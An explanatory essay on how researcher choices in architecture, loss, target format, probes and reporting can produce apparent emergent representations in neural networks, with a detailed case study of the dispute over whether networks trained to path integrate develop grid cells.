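# Researcher choices behind claims that representations emerge in trained neural networks

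## What it means to say that a representation emerged

A representation in an artificial neural network is a pattern of internal activity that varies with some quantity, such as the position of an animal in a room or the colour of a square on a game board. Researchers say that a representation emerged when it appeared through training and they had not built it in. Neuroscientists take such findings as clues to why brains have the cells they have, and people who study the inner workings of AI models take them as evidence of what a model has learned about the world. Both conclusions depend on the training task having produced the representation. But researchers make dozens of choices in such a study, and some of them can produce the representation, or the appearance of one, with little contribution from the task.

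### Networks, training and a small example

An artificial neural network is a program made up of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed transformation to the sum, such as turning negative sums into zero. It then passes on the resulting number, called its activity. The first layer takes in the input and the last gives the output. The units in between are called hidden units, and nobody specifies what they should compute. The network's architecture is the layout of its units and connections.

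Training begins with random weights. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the training target (the outputs the researcher wants, including the format that encodes them), and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This repeats thousands or millions of times. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed can end in different networks. In the simplest case, the loss depends only on the outputs, and what the hidden units come to do is a by-product. A common example, also given in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), is that networks trained to classify photographs come to detect edges and textures in early layers and recognise objects in deeper ones.

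Suppose a network learns to calculate the bill for carpeting a room from the room's width, its length and the price of carpet per square metre. Floor area is neither an input nor a training target. After training, a researcher records the activity of the hidden units for a few thousand rooms and fits a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probe predicts floor area almost perfectly, but this alone does not show that the network has discovered area.

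A linear probe may recover area from a network's hidden layer even if the network never computes area. Suppose a network is trained to calculate the cost of flooring from a room's length, its width and the price per square metre. If lengths and widths vary evenly and independently between 3 and 5 metres, a weighted sum of the two accounts for 99% of the variation in area, so the probe could succeed on a hidden layer that only passes its inputs along. The network also doesn't need area to do the task, since it could multiply length by price first and then by width.

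### How much the word "representation" promises

Researchers disagree about whether a pattern like this counts as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term into three levels. At the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The middle level requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or to be in a format that later stages could use. The usual test is whether a linear probe (one that only takes weighted sums) can recover the information. The strictest level requires the system to use the state, meaning that the state causally affects what the system does. Baker and colleagues point out that a linear probe cannot establish this causal effect.

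Some philosophers include the strict conditions in the definition of representation. In a 2023 proposal discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding says that activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activity can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three conditions. *Representation in large language models* rejects the third and objects that tying the definition to a particular task makes it less general.

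The permissive definition is more practical for judging experiments. Under it, "there is a representation of area" is a weak claim, and the questions of interest (whether training produced the representation, whether the network relies on it) each need separate evidence. Under a strict definition, the same sentence combines several claims, and a reader cannot tell which of them the experiment tested.

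### Two meanings of "emerge"

Research on language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, uses "emergence" in two ways. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found the word applied to sudden jumps in accuracy as models or their training data grow, and to capacities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Claims about representations belong with the second usage. If the carpet network formed a representation of area, that representation emerged whether it formed gradually or suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues, who approach the question from complexity science, also deny that emergence must be abrupt. They require a new, simpler description of the system that still predicts its behavior, and think "learning" would cover most of what language-model research calls emergence.

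The best-known statement of the abrupt sense is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. The choice of score can create such a curve. If a task has five steps that succeed independently, and an answer counts only when all five are right, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The score rises almost twentyfold while per-step accuracy less than doubles. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, noting that independence is only an approximation. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong symbols, the sudden gains became smooth. They also found that more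 than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

Scoring does not explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. The runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, whether they were scored by exact-match accuracy or by a continuous measure of error. The smooth growth with model size was mostly in the share of runs that succeeded. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. The probability of the correct next word stayed tiny and then jumped between two consecutive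 saved copies, at a different time for each seed. Transferring the later copy's attention patterns (which earlier words the model draws on at each position) into the earlier copy recovered much of the gain, so the jump reflected a change inside the network.

A representation can appear suddenly during training, say at step 8,000, because the format of the training target all but dictated it. Showing that the jump is real therefore doesn't settle whether the training setup built the representation in.

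### Researcher degrees of freedom

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used it for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to drop, which conditions to compare and what to control for. To show that these decisions can produce a false result, the paper reports an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. By a conventional analysis, those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard the instrumental piece (p = .040).

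They then simulated 15,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of 20 random numbers drawn from the same distribution, so that every "significant" difference was false. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test found no significant difference raised it to 7.7%, optional use of a control variable to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three conditions to 12.6%. Combining the first two choices gave 14.4%, the first three 30.9%, and all four 60.7%. A researcher free to make all four of these ordinary choices would therefore find a nonexistent effect more often than not.

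Simmons and colleagues stressed that ambiguity and the wish for a result are enough to cause this, without any malice. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have the problem if different data would have led to a different analysis. In their notation, a planned test is T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, fixed in advance. They believe researchers commonly run T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. Their example is the hypothesis that Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, as would an effect only among women or a difference between the sexes. The researcher reports whichever one the data show and feels that no other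 analysis was available.

In work on neural networks, a researcher degree of freedom is any choice in building, training, measuring or reporting that could reasonably have gone another way and may change the result. The percentages from psychology do not carry over, since they apply to small samples and a 5% significance test. More importantly, network researchers, unlike psychologists, build the subject of their experiments. Gelman and Loken worry mostly about results produced by noise, which tend to disappear when someone repeats the study. But if the training target forces a pattern to appear, the pattern will appear again with every new seed, and the result will look reliable.

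The choices enter in roughly this order.

1. The architecture comes first: how many units and layers, how they connect, what transformation each unit applies, whether activity may go below zero.
2. Next come the loss and the training target. If the carpet network learns the logarithm of the bill from the logarithms of its inputs, the product becomes a sum and the network never has to multiply at all. In networks trained to track position, a good deal of the dispute over grid cells (neurons that fire at the points of a regular triangular lattice of places) concerns how the researcher encoded the position that the network had to report.
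3. The data matter too. Let rooms range from 1 to 7 metres instead of 3 to 5, and the weighted sum of width and length accounts for 91% of the variation in area, down from 99%. The same probe score now means something different.
4. The researcher picks a layer and perhaps particular units. With thousands of units to look through, a few will resemble almost anything.
5. The readout is the procedure that turns activity into evidence. A sufficiently flexible probe could multiply width by length on its own, and the credit would go to the network.
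6. A score and a threshold then decide what counts, for example how closely a unit must follow area before it becomes an "area unit".
7. Last, the researcher decides what to report: which seeds, which settings, and whether to mention the runs that showed nothing.

Researchers can easily vary each of these choices, at least in small networks, which makes selective reporting easier. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrates this problem in a neighbouring field, behavioural experiments on language models. Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Someone could have picked three models with favourable results and presented them as a robustness check.

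### Five claims and the comparison each one needs

"A representation of area emerged" can mean any of five things. Each needs different experiments because each has a different rival explanation to rule out.

| Claim | What it asserts | The comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A readout can recover the quantity from the network's activity | The same readout applied to simple information about the input, here width and length |
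| Learned | Training put it there | The same readout on an untrained network of the same architecture |
| Due to the task | The stated task caused it | Networks of the same architecture trained on another task, or on the same task with another target format |
| General | It appears across reasonable setups | Runs with other seeds, sizes and settings, failures included |
| Used | It affects what the network does | A deliberate change to the activity, set against changes of equal size in random directions |

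A probe score alone doesn't support any of these very well, even the first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about the features inside networks into six levels, and even the weakest requires some decoder to do better than a specified predictor that has no access to the hidden activity. For the carpet network, that predictor is the weighted sum, which already reaches 99%, so only the remaining 1% can provide evidence from the probe that multiplication took place.

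The second row surprises people because random weights destroy less information than one would expect. An untrained layer mixes width and length in arbitrary proportions, and a probe can often separate them. Papers most often skip the third row. Suppose the researcher retrains the carpet network to output the length of skirting board a room needs, a task for which area is irrelevant. If the probe finds area just as easily as before, the representation of area did not depend on training the network to predict the carpet bill.

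Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, provides direct evidence for the last row that a variable can be decodable even when a test finds little sign that the model uses it. Xun studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion adjustable weights, at eight points in training. From the first of these points, step 1,000, a linear probe could read the target variable in every model, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xun then pushed the activity along the direction that the probe reads. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, this moved the answer no more than equal pushes in random directions did, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way. The test therefore gave almost no support for inferring use from the near-perfect probe scores. The models may still use the variable, since Xun made only one simple kind of edit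 at a single place in each network, and a more elaborate one might have worked. The probe scores also don't show that training created the variable, because the saved copies don't include an untrained network.

An intervention that changes the output also needs a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies language models explaining their own decisions when a known cue had been shown to sway those decisions. Transplanting activity from the decision into the explanation changed the explanation, but much of that effect was generic and could appear regardless of how the transplanted activity related to the cue. No estimator in the main analysis gave evidence of sensitivity to the cue that held up against its own control.

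The five claims are not a sequence in which each one requires those before it. An architecture can supply a representation that the network uses, with no learning involved, and a representation can be learned, used and due to the task in one setup but absent from another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the same warning about its six levels.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

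Researchers can state the right claim and still test it badly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four failures that researchers tend to lump together as fragility. Its title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish that appeared to show meaningful activity.

Estimation error, the familiar kind, occurs when the result changes with the seed, the dataset or the settings, or when the researcher runs many tests without correcting for their number. Misspecification occurs when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. For example, if the carpet network stored area nonlinearly, a linear probe would do badly, and the researcher might wrongly report that area was absent.

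Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The carpet network could multiply width by length first or length by price first, and because both orders give the same bill for every room, testing more rooms cannot distinguish them. Examining the network's hidden units helps, but a version of the same problem arises there. If two groups of hidden units both carry area and either is enough to produce the bill, switching off one group changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not use area. The remaining failure is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, as when they offer a good probe score as evidence that the network computes the quantity.

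According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null models can address much of the mismatch problem. A null model, usually an untrained network, lacks the claimed mechanism but goes through the same analysis. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems because narrower error bars don't resolve it. Researchers must either narrow the range of admissible explanations and say so, or test the network with richer queries, usually through more targeted interventions. That ranking seems right for claims about mechanism. For claims that a representation emerged, mismatch probably does more damage in practice, because researchers can easily get a probe score and write that "the network has learned" something.

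### Writing the claim down first

Suppose the probe explains 97% of the variation in area in the trained carpet network and 93% in an untrained one, and the researcher has to decide whether training produced the representation. Before seeing these results, the researcher might have said that a four-point gap would be too small to count. Afterwards, the same person can call it a clear improvement, or notice a wider gap in the second layer and decide that this is where one would expect area to be represented. Each of these choices is defensible, but the choice of analysis now depends on the data, which Gelman and Loken write as φ(y). The only reliable way to prevent this is to fix φ before y exists. In practice, this means writing a dated note that states which of the five claims is being tested, along with the quantity, the layer, the readout, the score, and the comparison and margin that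 would count as success or failure.

Some recent studies of networks set their criteria in advance. Xun froze the thresholds and decision rules, along with a rule that the paper must not claim a "law" if the tests came out unclear. Both main hypotheses came out indeterminate, and the paper reports them that way. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, committed its metrics, thresholds and predictions to version control before the data existed. Its ledger lists a failed pilot prediction alongside the four that passed in the main grid. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that setting a numerical bar beforehand prevents researchers from quietly replacing a claim that misses it with a weaker one that passes. By its own account, three of that project's most useful results came from failures that could not be argued away because the bars were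 already set.

Advance commitment still allows exploration, and requires only that researchers label exploratory results as such and test them again. This answers one of the standard objections Vaccaro discusses, that advance commitment stifles discovery because many good findings start as surprises. Researchers studying representations need room to explore, because they usually have to look inside a network before they have a claim to write down. A harder objection is that a researcher can explore at length, settle on the pipeline that works, and then register it as if it were new. Vaccaro would require researchers to report their pilot work, but concedes that a dishonest one can still lie. Network research has a better safeguard available, because researchers can train new networks. *Natural Ungrokking* set aside three seeds before any training on them, trained networks from them with the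 same settings, and left the results unexamined for a later round of registered predictions.

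## Vary the architecture, loss and target in networks trained to track position

Since 2018, neuroscientists have disagreed about whether training a network to track its position is enough to make it develop grid cells. Several groups reported that it was. Another group then trained more than 11,000 networks on the same task, varying the architecture, loss and training target, and found that most tracked position well without any grid cells.

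### Grid cells and path integration

Some neurons fire depending on where an animal is. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is at one spot or at a few scattered spots. A grid cell, in the adjacent medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers usually call the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells form a handful of groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

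Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away. A simulation does this in short time steps:

new position = old position + velocity × length of the time step

Grid cells look well suited to tracking position. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why, using a single module as an example. If one of its cells is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice sits one step further north. The same rule holds everywhere in the room. If cells fired at irregular spots instead, the brain would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

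Experiments on animals also suggest that grid cells serve path integration, but they are hard to interpret. Mice with disrupted grid cells do worse at path integration, yet experimenters struggle to disrupt grid cells alone, or to design a task that a mouse can solve only by path integration. Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated this evidence after reviewers for the journal *eLife* raised such doubts. Trained networks seemed to offer another source of evidence, because if a network that learns only path integration develops grid cells, that is some reason to think that brains have them for the same purpose.

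### The original reports

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 hidden units to track a simulated animal's position. In a recurrent network, units receive one another's activity from the previous time step, which lets the network keep a running estimate of position. At each step, the network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x- and y-coordinates. They then plotted each unit's average activity at every location. Some of these firing maps showed a regular lattice, a result the researchers called surprising. They suggested that grid cells and similar neurons may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently".

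Cueva and Wei reported that the lattices depended on the training conditions. In a square arena the lattices were rectangular, unlike those of rats, and they came closer to triangular only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Lattices appeared only when the researchers added noise to the units and set the speed input to zero for much of the time, which forced the network to maintain its estimate of position. The loss also had to include a penalty on high activity, which they described as a metabolic cost.

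Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used a more elaborate network, with the activity of a set of artificial place cells as its training target. The grid-like units were in a separate layer after the recurrent part, and the researchers applied dropout to that layer, silencing a random half of its units at a time during training. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". DeepMind (2018) called the units "strikingly similar to biological grid cells" in its announcement of the work.

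In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, set out to connect such trained networks with older models in which researchers had wired the connections by hand. A fuller account followed from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They trained three kinds of network on artificial place cells and got the same three outcomes in each:

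- When the place cells had broad, simple bumps of activity, the networks learned square lattices.
- When each place cell had a surround, a ring around its preferred spot where its activity dropped below the resting level, the networks learned irregular, roughly periodic patterns.
- When the place cells had a surround and the hidden units (or, in one network, the connections) could not go negative, the networks learned hexagonal lattices.

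Sorscher and colleagues wrote in their abstract that hexagonal grids "arise in neural networks trained to path integrate under simple biologically plausible constraints" and are "ubiquitous in path-integrator circuits".

### Scoring a firing map

These reports usually use the grid score to decide whether a unit's firing map is a grid. The researcher first compares the map with shifted copies of itself. This gives a new map centred on zero shift, which doesn't depend on where in the room the lattice sits. They then rotate the new map and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150. In its common forms, the score is the correlation at 60 and 120 degrees minus the correlation at the other three angles. If the correlation is 0.7 at 60 and 120 degrees and −0.2 at the other three, the score is 0.9. A square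 lattice gets a low score because it matches itself at 90 degrees, so researchers use a separate 90-degree score to find square lattices.

A map can score highly without being a grid. Suppose a researcher assigns a random number to every point on the arena floor, then smooths the result (low-pass filtering) so that neighbouring points have similar values. This produces a scatter of blobs of similar size. If only a few blobs fit in the arena, some maps will resemble part of a hexagonal lattice by chance, and the best of several thousand may look convincing. Such maps make a good null model because no network computed them.

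Sorscher and colleagues applied this test to Banino and colleagues' network and found that its units scored no higher than filtered noise. The top units also looked irregular. So neither of the two founding reports had reproduced the lattice found in rats, since one described square lattices and the other described patterns that chance could explain.

### The sweep

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), asked how likely a network trained to path integrate is to develop grid cells. They started from the earlier papers' code and simulated an animal moving around a square arena 2.2 metres on each side. The network received the starting position and then the velocity at each step, and had to report the position.

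They varied almost everything else. They used four recurrent architectures, one simple and three (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN) with gates that control what the network keeps in memory. They also used four activation functions (which transform each unit's summed input), three optimizers (which adjust the weights) and five target formats. These four choices alone allow 240 combinations. The loss depended on the target format, with squared error for coordinates, a measure of distance for polar positions, and cross-entropy, which compares two distributions, for artificial place cells. They also varied dropout, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights and the seed. For place-cell targets, they varied the width of the bumps, whether all bumps had the same width, the number of bumps per cell, and the size and strength of the surround.

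A network counted as having learned the task if the position decoded from its output was off by less than 10 cm. A network that always guessed the centre of the arena would be off by about 84 cm on average, if the animal visited every part equally. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main comparison. This very lenient rule counts too many networks, since a unit with three blobs of activity in a triangle can score well without any repeating pattern.

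Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and only about 10% of those had units that could pass as grid-like, according to *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), an announcement from the McGovern Institute, where Fiete works. Of the 11,000 networks, roughly 9,900 could therefore path integrate, and roughly 1,000 had at least one candidate grid unit.

### The format of the target decides

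Most networks learned to path integrate regardless of the target's format, but whether they developed grid-like units depended almost entirely on that format.

| Target | What the network had to output | Lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | The x- and y-coordinates | None |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | None |
| Gaussian | The activity of many place cells, each a smooth bump around its own spot | None; some units scored well without a repeating pattern |
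| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a wider bump subtracted to create a surround | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes | A rescaled relative of the difference of Gaussians | Yes, at suitable widths |

The rows share the same animal, arena and task, and differ only in how the network has to output the position. The carpet network described earlier had the same problem on a smaller scale, since replacing the bill with its logarithm removed the need to multiply.

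Even difference-of-softmaxes targets produced grids only at some widths. The activity of a Gaussian place cell at a distance d from its preferred spot is exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the width. If σ is 12 cm, the activity falls to 61% of its peak at 12 cm and to 14% at 24 cm. For the difference of softmaxes, σ is the width of the central bump. A value of 12 cm favoured grids, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that modest changes to it could make them disappear. Wider bumps also gave grids with wider spacing. Almost every network had a single spacing, whereas a rat's grid cells have several. Researchers couldn't use such a model to predict the spacings found in the brain, because they had set the network's spacing themselves by choosing σ.

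Real place cells are also much more varied than these targets. They respond to areas of different sizes, and the McGovern Institute notes that a single cell can respond to as many as 20 locations. Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that worked best for grids and changed only the target, to make it more realistic. They gave each artificial place cell a random number of bumps, four on average, with widths from 6 cm to 1 metre. The networks still tracked position with low error, but grids no longer appeared. This is probably the most damaging result in the paper, because the earlier reports had justified the place-cell target by its resemblance to the hippocampus, and the grids disappeared when that resemblance became closer.

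The sweep doesn't refute every earlier finding. Schaeffer and colleagues list a penalty on large weights among their settings, but not the added noise, the interrupted speed input or the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei needed to get lattices. The empty Cartesian row shows that path integration with coordinates as the target is not enough by itself to produce lattices. Cueva and Wei had never found that it was, although this is hardly clear from their abstract.

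### The defence

Sorscher and colleagues could accept most of the table, because their theory already included the conditions. In a short summary on the first page of their 2023 paper, they call non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs essential. So when a network without a surround forms no hexagonal grids, the result supports their theory. The theory also explains the earlier results, since it predicts square lattices for broad targets and irregular patterns where activity can go negative. Frey, Mathis and Mathis, who were outside both groups, read the work this way in their commentary *NeuroAI* (2023), and saw the achievement as identifying the exact choices that lead to hexagonal grids.

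Sorscher and colleagues varied the penalty on large weights and found that non-negative networks had higher average grid scores at every penalty strength. They also found that the states a network's activity settles into when the animal stands still form a doughnut-shaped surface, as they do in older hand-built models of grid cells. Recordings from the entorhinal cortex have the same shape. The shape is partly expected, because any population of units sharing one lattice returns to the same state repeatedly as the animal crosses the room. But nobody had specified that the network should hold its states steady without movement, and training produced a solution that resembles the hand-built one.

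Dorrell and Whittington call the sensitivity to settings interesting but "clearly not fatal since the brain could simply use these parameters". Evolution and development often tune organs this way. A lens forms a sharp image only if its curvature falls within a narrow range, and this is no reason to doubt what eyes are for. On this view, a sweep of settings measures what share of possible networks have grids, which is little evidence about whether the brain uses settings that produce them.

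A reviewer of their article objected that modellers were trying to find out what grid cells are for while also searching for the settings that produce them. Someone who adjusts the settings until grids appear can't offer those grids as evidence of what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they had never found this criticism as damning as its proponents did. Almost every theory has parameters, they argued, and if a theory works only for a narrow range of parameter values, that just means it is correct within that range.

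Their reply works for a conditional claim, such as "path integration with this target and non-negative units gives hexagonal grids", but it does not support the broader claim that networks develop grids because they path integrate. The conditions can also be tested, and Dorrell and Whittington themselves consider the surround a more serious threat to the theory than the fine-tuning, because the theory requires a difference of Gaussians and a plain Gaussian fits place cells in the hippocampus better. They say the link could be an interesting prediction about the brain, but they know of no evidence for it.

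### The rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues responded to the sweep in a November 2022 preprint. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). According to this reply, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had taken the sweep as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that existing theory already covered the results. Schaeffer and colleagues denied making that accusation. They objected that researchers had picked an improbable target because it produced grids, and had then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration.

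The wording partly supports them. In a 2020 draft, Sorscher and colleagues wrote that grids "arise generically" in biologically plausible networks trained to path integrate. The published abstract dropped "generically" and added the phrase about constraints. Neither the abstract nor the list of highlights mentions the surround, though the short summary on the same page does. Someone who read only the abstract and highlights would think that non-negative firing was the only special condition.

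The two groups also disagreed about facts, above all about plain Gaussian targets, which matter because they are easier to justify biologically than targets with a surround. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the other group maintained in its preprint that Gaussian targets do lead to grid cells with the right settings, and released new code that produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues examined that code and found that it did not use the simple recurrent network of the earlier papers. Its architecture resembled that of Banino and colleagues, with the lattices in a separate layer under 50% dropout. When they lowered the dropout, the lattices disappeared and the network tracked position as well as before. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or switching the optimizer also removed the lattices. The learning rate's effect on accuracy is less clear,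 since the main text reports no effect on path integration while a caption in the appendix reports that a higher rate improved it.

Schaeffer and colleagues then retrained the simple recurrent networks on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm. They used both units that cannot go negative, for which the theory predicts hexagonal lattices, and units that can, for which it predicts square ones. For comparison, they scored filtered noise and networks trained on the difference of softmaxes at 12 cm. At almost every setting of the noise filter, the Gaussian networks scored lower than the noise for the lattice type the theory predicted. The comparison networks beat most of the noise, so the test could detect lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite independent work from 2022 by Xu and colleagues, in which Gaussian targets produced lattices only after the researchers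 added a loss term that makes distances in the network's activity match distances in the room.

The dispute over width can be explained more simply by the ranges tested. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the preprint found grids to be robust for widths between 11 and 13 cm, whereas their own sweep had covered 8 to 20 cm. The only other difference they could find in the published settings was the number of hidden units, which was 1,024 in their networks and 4,096 in the preprint's. When they repeated the sweep with 4,096 units, the grids were as sensitive to width as before, though every network still decoded position with low error. Both findings can be true, since grids may survive a change of one centimetre but not of several. Whether that counts as robust depends on how much real place cells vary in width, and they vary by far more than a centimetre.

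In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues also challenged the claim that non-negative firing favours hexagonal lattices over square ones. They found both kinds in the same networks when the target was the difference of softmaxes. Making the units non-negative raised the hexagonal scores but raised the square scores more. They had trained these networks twenty times as long as Sorscher and colleagues had, so unfinished training can't account for the square lattices. The theory still correctly predicts that a target with a surround favours periodic patterns, but it is less reliable at predicting which pattern a particular network will learn.

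### Which claims the sweep tests

The sweep tests two of the five possible claims about emergence: that grid units are general, and that they are due to the task. Grid units were not general across the range of seeds, architectures and settings it covered. To test whether they are due to the task, the sweep kept the task fixed and changed the format of the target. Most networks path integrated without grid units, so path integration is not sufficient to produce them.

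This leaves open whether path integration contributes anything, which can be tested by keeping the same target and removing path integration. Sorscher and colleagues trained three networks, one of which received place-cell activity directly, with no velocity to add up. It still learned hexagonal lattices when the place cells had a surround and the connections could not be negative, so the hexagonal pattern does not depend on path integration. But Dorrell and Whittington point out that without path integration, the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which nobody has observed in animals. When the network must also path integrate, the lattices align and form a proper module. Path integration therefore seems to contribute the shared orientation, a real feature of grid cells that scoring units one at a time cannot detect.

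The sweep also doesn't test whether the networks use their grid units. Dorrell and Whittington describe work by Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues in which networks could track position without their grid units, and units that fire in parallel stripes seemed to do the path integration. In such a network the grids would be a by-product of the target, even though they resemble the part of the brain the model was meant to explain.

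Schaeffer and colleagues could not train every combination of settings, so they concentrated on the region where earlier papers had found grids. A broader sample of the same options would probably have produced grids in even fewer than 10% of networks, which strengthens the case that grids are rare. For the same reason, the 10% figure is not the probability that a path-integrating network will develop grids.

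The sweep also provides no evidence about design choices it did not include. Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration does lead to grid cells when combined with an accurate code for position and limits on activity, and they cite models with several modules as evidence. One of those models comes from Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues themselves. Its loss rewards the network for path integrating and for keeping the codes of different positions apart, rather than for matching place cells or coordinates.

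## Work out how the target produces the pattern

Most networks in the sweep tracked position without grids, and lattices appeared only when the target had a surround. For grid cells, a theory can explain why, which a sweep cannot do. The theory predicts a lattice and its spacing from the target alone, before anyone trains a network. Where that prediction matches what a network learns, the task contributes little to the lattice.

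### From place cells to waves

The core of the theory comes from Dordek and colleagues, who in 2016 trained a one-layer network on the activity of simulated place cells, with no movement to integrate. The network learned square lattices, and hexagonal ones when they ruled out negative values. Sorscher and colleagues extended the analysis to recurrent networks and called the result a unified theory.

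The theory concerns the last step of the network's calculation. To output the activity of the place cells, the network takes weighted sums of its hidden units' firing maps, so training has to find maps from which weighted sums can rebuild the targets. If the output weights are always at their best values and the maps don't overlap, only one property of the targets matters. This is their spatial correlation Σ, a table that lists how similar the target activity is at every pair of places. During training, a single unit's map g then changes according to

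rate of change of g = Σg − λg

where the λ term keeps the map from growing without limit. Two places with similar targets push the unit's activity in the same direction, and two places with opposite targets push it in opposite directions.

Any firing map is a sum of waves, each with a direction and a spatial frequency k in radians per metre (its wavelength is 2π/k). If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the similarity of two places depends only on the distance between them. Σ then multiplies each wave by its power in the target, which is the square of its amplitude in a single place cell's map, without mixing the waves. Growth is exponential, so small differences in power lead to large differences in amplitude over time. In the time that the strongest wave grows a millionfold, a wave with half its power grows only a thousandfold.

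The pattern therefore depends on which frequency has the most power in the target. For a plain Gaussian bump, that frequency is zero, which corresponds to a flat map. Subtracting a wider bump, which contains mostly low frequencies, creates a surround and removes the low frequencies from the target. This leaves a band of intermediate frequencies, so the target acts as a bandpass filter.

Sorscher and colleagues found square lattices with broad Gaussian targets, which the theory attributes to the room. Only certain waves fit into a small box, and the longest ones run parallel to its walls, so they combine into squares. Schaeffer and colleagues object that a lattice produced this way should change with the size and shape of the room, whereas a rat's grid stays much the same in familiar rooms of different sizes.

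### Why the lattice is hexagonal

The filter selects a frequency but no direction. Waves of the favoured frequency can run at any angle, and a network free to combine them learns the irregular patterns described earlier. The preference for hexagons comes from the rule that activity cannot go negative. Sorscher and colleagues treat this rule as a penalty on negative values and expand it into terms in g, g² and g³. The first two treat all the combinations alike. The cubic term multiplies waves in threes, and averaged over the floor such a product vanishes unless

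k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

where each k is now an arrow that gives a wave's direction as well as its frequency. Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle. Three waves at those angles, with their crests lined up, make a hexagonal lattice.

A rougher way to see this is to compare how far each pattern falls below zero. Two perpendicular waves that each run from −1 to 1 add up to a square lattice that runs from −2 to 2. Three such waves at the hexagonal angles add up to 3 where their crests meet but never fall below −1.5. When both patterns are scaled to the same average power, the lowest value is −2 for the square lattice and about −1.2 for the hexagonal one. Cutting off the negative part therefore distorts the hexagonal pattern less.

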